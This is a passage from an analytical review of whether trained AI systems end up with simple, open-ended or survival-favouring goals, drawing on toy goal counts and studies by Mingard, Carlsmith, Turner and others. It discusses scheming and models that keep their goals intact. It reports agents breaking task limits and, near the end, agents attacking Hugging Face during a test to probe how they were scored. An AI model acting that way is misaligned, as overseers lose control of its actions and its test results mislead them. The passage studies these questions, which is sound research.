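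Turner also imagined training an agent in the game Minecraft with a reward based on the iron ore and coal in nearby chests after two days of game time. The reward multiplies each amount by a number, which may be negative, and adds the results. If either number is positive, a competent agent stays alive to collect that material. If both are negative, it makes sure the chests are empty, and survival doesn't matter much. Swapping two negative numbers leaves both negative, so how often goals favor survival depends on how often they contain a positive number.

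Simplicity affects this in two ways. Short goals mention fewer things, so they should favour survival less often. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a goal that mentions ten materials has at least one positive number in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, while a goal that mentions one material has a positive number only half the time. But "less iron" may take more bits than "more iron". If the 16-symbol toy language had a symbol for iron, "count iron" would take 8 bits and "negate count iron" 12, which gives the first goal 16 times the weight. If the language also had a symbol for counting downwards, the two goals would have equal weight.

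### Counting short goals in a fixed language

To find out what short goals usually favour, someone would have to choose a language, list its short goals and work out what each one recommends in a given situation. In a very small example, an agent has one paperclip, which is safe. It can switch off for good or stay on, and if it stays on it can make more paperclips or destroy the one it has. The toy language includes a symbol, "off", that tests whether a machine is off, and the agent is the only machine.

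| Program | Bits | Weight | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| count clip | 8 | 1 | staying on, to make more |
| exists clip | 8 | 1 | neither |
| exists off | 8 | 1 | switching off |
| negate count clip | 12 | 1/16 | staying on, to destroy the paperclip |
| negate exists clip | 12 | 1/16 | staying on, to destroy the paperclip |
| negate exists off | 12 | 1/16 | staying on |

Four of the six goals favour staying on, but they have only 37% of the weight. Changing the vocabulary changes these shares completely. The next table assumes that a concept without its own symbol takes 12 extra bits to describe.

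| How the goals count | Favour staying on | Favour neither | Favour switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| By simplicity, with symbols for "clip" and "off" | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| By simplicity, with no symbol for "off" | 53% | 47% | 0.01% |
| By simplicity, with no symbol for "clip" | 6% | 0.02% | 94% |

A larger list would not remove the dependence on language. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* describes an attempt to estimate how likely AI training is to end in catastrophe, by modelling it as a process that rules out some value functions and then picks from the rest with a simplicity prior. If even one catastrophic function remains, the choice of universal machine can bring the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily close to 1, or arbitrarily close to 0 if the machine favours a harmless function instead.

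Mindermann and Armstrong warned about this trick, which uses a language contrived to give a chosen goal a very short code. The post suggests choosing a machine that matches the tendencies of a particular training process, but says this is hard to do.

A more informative count could use several languages chosen in advance, some with symbols for the agent's actions and some without. A computer could list every program of up to about 20 bits, roughly a million in all, and stop any that ran too long. For each goal, it would find the best policies in environments that offer shutdown, extra resources or both. Goals that favour neither option would need to be counted separately, since they may make up a large share of the shortest goals. If staying on were favoured by a wide margin in every language, that would be much better evidence than the theorems provide. If the favoured option changed with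 the language, as it does in the table, the question would remain open until someone could say which language suits real systems.

The count should also record how much each goal would lead an agent to take. An agent with the goal "negate exists clip" has reason to stay on just long enough to destroy one paperclip, while an agent with the goal "count clip" has reason to stay on as long as there is steel. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that value their other goals so highly that achievable gains could outweigh the harm of disempowering people. If an agent cared about people to a limited extent and also had the goal "count clip", a large enough supply of steel could outweigh its concern for them. The goal "exists clip" could not have this effect in the same way, because the agent would gain nothing more once the paperclip was safe.

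## Whether trained systems end up with simple goals

A simplicity prior over goals matters for real AI systems only if training picks goals in a similar way. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether it does, but researchers have measured which functions neural networks tend to compute and studied what language models choose and do.

### Simple functions

A neural network often has far more adjustable numbers, called parameters, than training examples. Such a network could fit its examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give wrong answers on new cases. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea that networks still do well on new cases because they are biased toward simple functions.

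The researchers studied functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They set a small network's parameters at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by writing out its 128 outputs and applying a compression method that shortens strings with repeated patterns. The chance of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, as it does under a simplicity prior.

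The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training examples would do no better than chance on the rest. They weakened some networks' preference for simplicity by drawing their starting parameters from a wider range. On simple functions, these networks made significantly more errors than the others, and on very complex functions both groups did badly.

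Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, a simple result is not necessarily likely overall, because there are many more complex functions. In the networks with the strong preference for simplicity, these two effects roughly cancelled, so an untrained network was about as likely to compute a high-complexity function as a low-complexity one. If goals worked the same way, long goals as a group would be about as likely as short ones.

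After training, however, the function that the strongly biased networks reached most often was usually simpler than the correct one. People who expect open-ended goals predict this kind of error, since a network that errs towards simplicity might leave out a limit that its training rarely tested.

### Simple functions without simple goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This is a stricter test for having a goal than behaving as if one had it. A network that always answers 0 computes about the simplest function there is, but it has no goal in this sense.

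A short goal can also produce a complicated function. Suppose a network sees a small maze and outputs the first step of the shortest route to a coin. "Reach the coin" is a short goal, but the correct first steps for 128 mazes may form a string with few repeated patterns, which the compression method would rate as complex. It would rate "always go right" as much simpler. The preference that Mingard and colleagues measured could therefore favour a crude habit over a planner with a short goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level may have learned such a habit.

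Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that trained systems end up with simple goals. A preference for simple functions may help training succeed because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. This explains why a system might learn simple beliefs, but unless some moral view is objectively true, there are no correct goals for a simple guess to match. Training could still extend the preference to goals, since the same procedure adjusts all of a network's parameters.

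### How much a simpler goal saves

The argument that simplicity favours scheming (faking good behaviour to gain power) assumes that models differ only in their goals. In Evan Hubinger's analysis, which Carlsmith discusses, a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its picture of the world, its planning method and its goal. Many long-term goals can motivate scheming, so training can probably produce one simpler than the goal the developers intended.

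Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to measure the saving. The first is the length of a computer program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language. The second is the number of parameters the network uses. He prefers the second because spare parameters can be used for other things that increase reward, which creates pressure toward simplicity during training.

He first estimates the size of a whole concept. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A model that lacked the concept of honesty would therefore save at most a millionth of its capacity. But a scheming model also needs the concept in order to appear honest, so his final estimate of the saving is at most 50 parameters.

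The size of this small saving depends on how a model stores its concepts. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list with "pleasure" at number 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at number 125,355. Referring to "pleasure" takes about 4 bits, and referring to "wabi-sabi" takes about 17. If simple concepts come first, a scheming model can have a goal near the top of the list. But the list may instead start with concepts that matter often during training, including the intended goal and reward itself. A scheming model may also need extra parameters to work out when to behave well and when to stop.

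Even a saving this small would matter a great deal if training favoured short goals as steeply as a simplicity prior does. Mingard and colleagues provide some evidence for such a steep preference, but only for functions with 128 possible inputs, and they did not measure goals.

A steep preference would also weaken the motive for scheming. Carlsmith notes that a model may have no reason to start faking good behaviour to protect its goal if training will keep simplifying that goal anyway.

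### What reward leaves behind

Turner disputes the assumption that a trained system's goal will resemble its reward function. In the 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target", he argues that reward changes a system, but the system need not come to value reward. When an action earns reward, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the action. For example, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will usually have been processing information about rubbish and bins when it succeeded. Training therefore strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish, and the robot may never represent the reward.

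If Turner is right, training may rarely produce the kind of agent that the theory of reward maximizers describes. His account also gives less reason to expect a single short goal, because training could build up many separate tendencies, each tied to the situations in which it earned reward. The weak point in his account is that a capable system may know how its trainers score it. If it thinks about the scoring when it earns reward, training will strengthen that thinking too, and the system could develop a concern with reward in the same way.

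Maier, Maier and David (2025) also argue, in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that training doesn't produce models that satisfy the objective their developers specified. They say some deviation is certain because a network can only approximate the best solution, learns from limited data and is trained by an imperfect search. They conclude that developers can't tell which deviations will stay harmless as systems become more capable, which is more worrying than Turner's argument might suggest.

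Thorstad thinks that no known case of an unintended goal comes close to the kind of failure that would threaten humanity, and that many involve very simple systems. One agent was trained to open chests with keys, but where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to cut down trees quickly where trees were plentiful, and caused deforestation elsewhere. Both agents kept taking more of something, as an agent with an open-ended goal would. But an agent that simply moves towards any key it sees would do the same, and these cases don't show whether either agent would have planned ahead to get more.

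### Losing hold of a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity within limits. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple simulations, with 100 steps per trial and 10 trials per model. In one, the model had to keep a level near a target while random changes pushed the level up or down. At each step the model chose how much to add and earned one point per unit added. Whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

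Both models sometimes drove one level far above its target when they had two independent levels to control. In one trial, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly at first, then began adding 15, then 20, 25 and 30 units to the second level, continuing the pattern up to 325. The level ended 10,978 units above its target of 100. In another trial, the same model finished 227 units above target.

GPT-4o mini does not seem to have been acting as a paperclip maximizer, despite the resemblance. When it added 325 units, it earned 325 points for the addition but lost more than 100,000 for exceeding the target. An agent that maximized its total points would have stopped long before. The pattern also continued after interruptions. The model added 80 units, paused for one step, then added 85. That looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to raise a level as high as possible.

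In another simulation, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total at every step from the eleventh onwards. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. On the last step, the 10 units earned about 0.9 points, whereas adding them to the second total would have earned about 6.3. The penalty for imbalance on that step was 460 points. A hint about balance in the instructions improved results but did not prevent every failure.

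Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the models' behaviour resembles that of runaway optimizers. They suggest several possible causes, including imitation of the model's own earlier actions and a learned tendency to maximize when uncertain, but don't claim that any of them is correct. They don't report how often the failures occurred, and some trials succeeded throughout. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

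A few changes to the simulation would help to separate the explanations.

| Change | If the model is repeating a pattern | If it has lost track of the instructions | If it has a goal of raising the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the record of its past actions | it stops | it may stop, since there is less text to follow | it continues |
| Restate the target at every step | it may continue | it stops | it continues |
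| Block the usual action and offer an unfamiliar way to raise the level | it keeps trying the usual action | it has no consistent response | it uses the new way |

The original simulations gave models the full record at every step, although the task didn't require it. The last change matters most for the danger from resource-hungry agents, because a system that only repeats a pattern has no reason to look for more resources when the pattern stops working.

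### Consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* looked for goals in what language models say they prefer. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rarer in more capable models and made up less than 1% of sampled cases for the largest ones. When asked open questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

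These results suggest consistency, but a consistent utility function need not be short. The fitted function has a separate average and spread for each of the 500 outcomes, so it contains 1,000 numbers. The researchers also found that a weighted sum of the models' internal activity predicted the fitted values, and that it did so better for larger models. Such a sum might let a model evaluate outcomes compactly using concepts it already has, but it would typically have thousands of weights.

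When the outcomes were different quantities of the same thing, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' choices well. Such a curve describes an open-ended goal, but the results don't show that it would hold for quantities much larger than those tested.

The researchers also labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. The models moderately favoured outcomes with more non-coercive power, and this did not change as models became more capable. Most of the larger models came to strongly disfavour coercive power. If capability alone made models favour power, we would expect these preferences to grow with capability. But larger models more strongly disfavoured futures in which their own preferences would reverse, which fits the argument that capable agents protect their goals. The researchers add that this does not show that present-day models resist changes to their values.

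*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that these tests overstate how consistent models are. If a model prefers A to B, they reason, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the same set and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making seven levels. They had each model compare every level with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. This gives 3,000 sequences of seven results per model, and a sequence passes if the model never chooses a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

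| Model | Sequences that pass without reasoning | Sequences that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did not do best, and letting a model reason before answering helped more than using a larger one. The test is strict, since one small dip is enough to fail a sequence, and the models did much better than random answering would. But neither an open-ended goal nor a satiable one explains the dips. An agent with an open-ended goal for some quantity should never choose it less often when there is more of it, and an agent with a satiable goal should at worst become indifferent to further increases.

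The researchers left out outcomes about power-seeking and self-preservation because the original set included these in different degrees, so the test doesn't cover the preferences that matter most for whether models are resource-hungry. Both studies also rely on models' answers to questions. A model may give consistent answers without acting on them, or act on a goal that none of the questions covers.

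### Goals that people assign

Models that act on a task usually get their goal from the user. In *ManagerBench* (2025), many models chose harmful options to reach an operational goal they had been given, although they rated the options' harm much as people did. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o showed that a model can recognize a moral objection to a plan, but *ManagerBench* suggests that recognizing harm is often not enough to stop a model from choosing it. The failure is in how models weigh an assigned goal against other considerations, so it is little evidence of what they would pursue without one.

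*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested whether eight models would keep to set limits in simulated economic tasks. The share of cases in which a model broke the limits ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and was 10.7% for GPT-5.4. These are failures to follow instructions, and the overall rates can't show whether a model ignored a limit because it had a stronger goal or because it handled the limit badly. They do show that agents don't always keep to a limit written into their task.

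In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

Habit or inattention can't easily explain such behaviour, since the agents found new ways to reach a goal and recognized that the attack was outside their task. Passing a test is a limited goal, so the incident supports Bostrom's warning that a limited goal may not limit what an agent does to reach it. But it doesn't show that the goal was simple, that it would have lasted beyond the test, or that the agents valued a high score for its own sake. Training may instead have strengthened a tendency to work out how a task is scored, as Turner's account would allow, or the agents may have pursued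 the assigned task by improper means.

### Measuring which goals training picks

A more direct experiment would train many small networks in a setting where a limited goal and an unlimited one earn the same reward. Suppose every training level contains ten coins and ends when the agent has collected them all. "Collect ten coins" and "collect as many coins as possible" then lead to the same behaviour. The training would also teach the agents to fetch keys and open doors to reach coins behind locked doors.

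Researchers could then test 1,000 trained networks on levels with 30 coins, 20 of them behind a locked door. Agents with the limited goal would stop at ten coins, while those with the unlimited goal would fetch the key. Agents that only walk towards visible coins would also stop at the door, so some tests should leave more than ten coins in plain sight. If the limit adds three bits to a goal's description and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, about eight networks would learn the unlimited goal for every one that learned the limited goal.

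Finding that ratio once would not be enough, because something else about the levels might cause it. The researchers should repeat the training with limits that take more or fewer bits to describe, and check whether the share of limited goals halves with each extra bit. If the share hardly changed, that would support Carlsmith's suspicion that small differences in description length have too little effect on training to matter.

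The same experiment could address the dispute about language. Before the main training, the researchers could teach half of the networks to recognize groups of exactly ten objects, so that they already had the concept of ten. If these networks learned the limited goal more often than the others, the description length that matters would be the length in the network's own concepts, and a developer could make a limit more likely by teaching the concept first.
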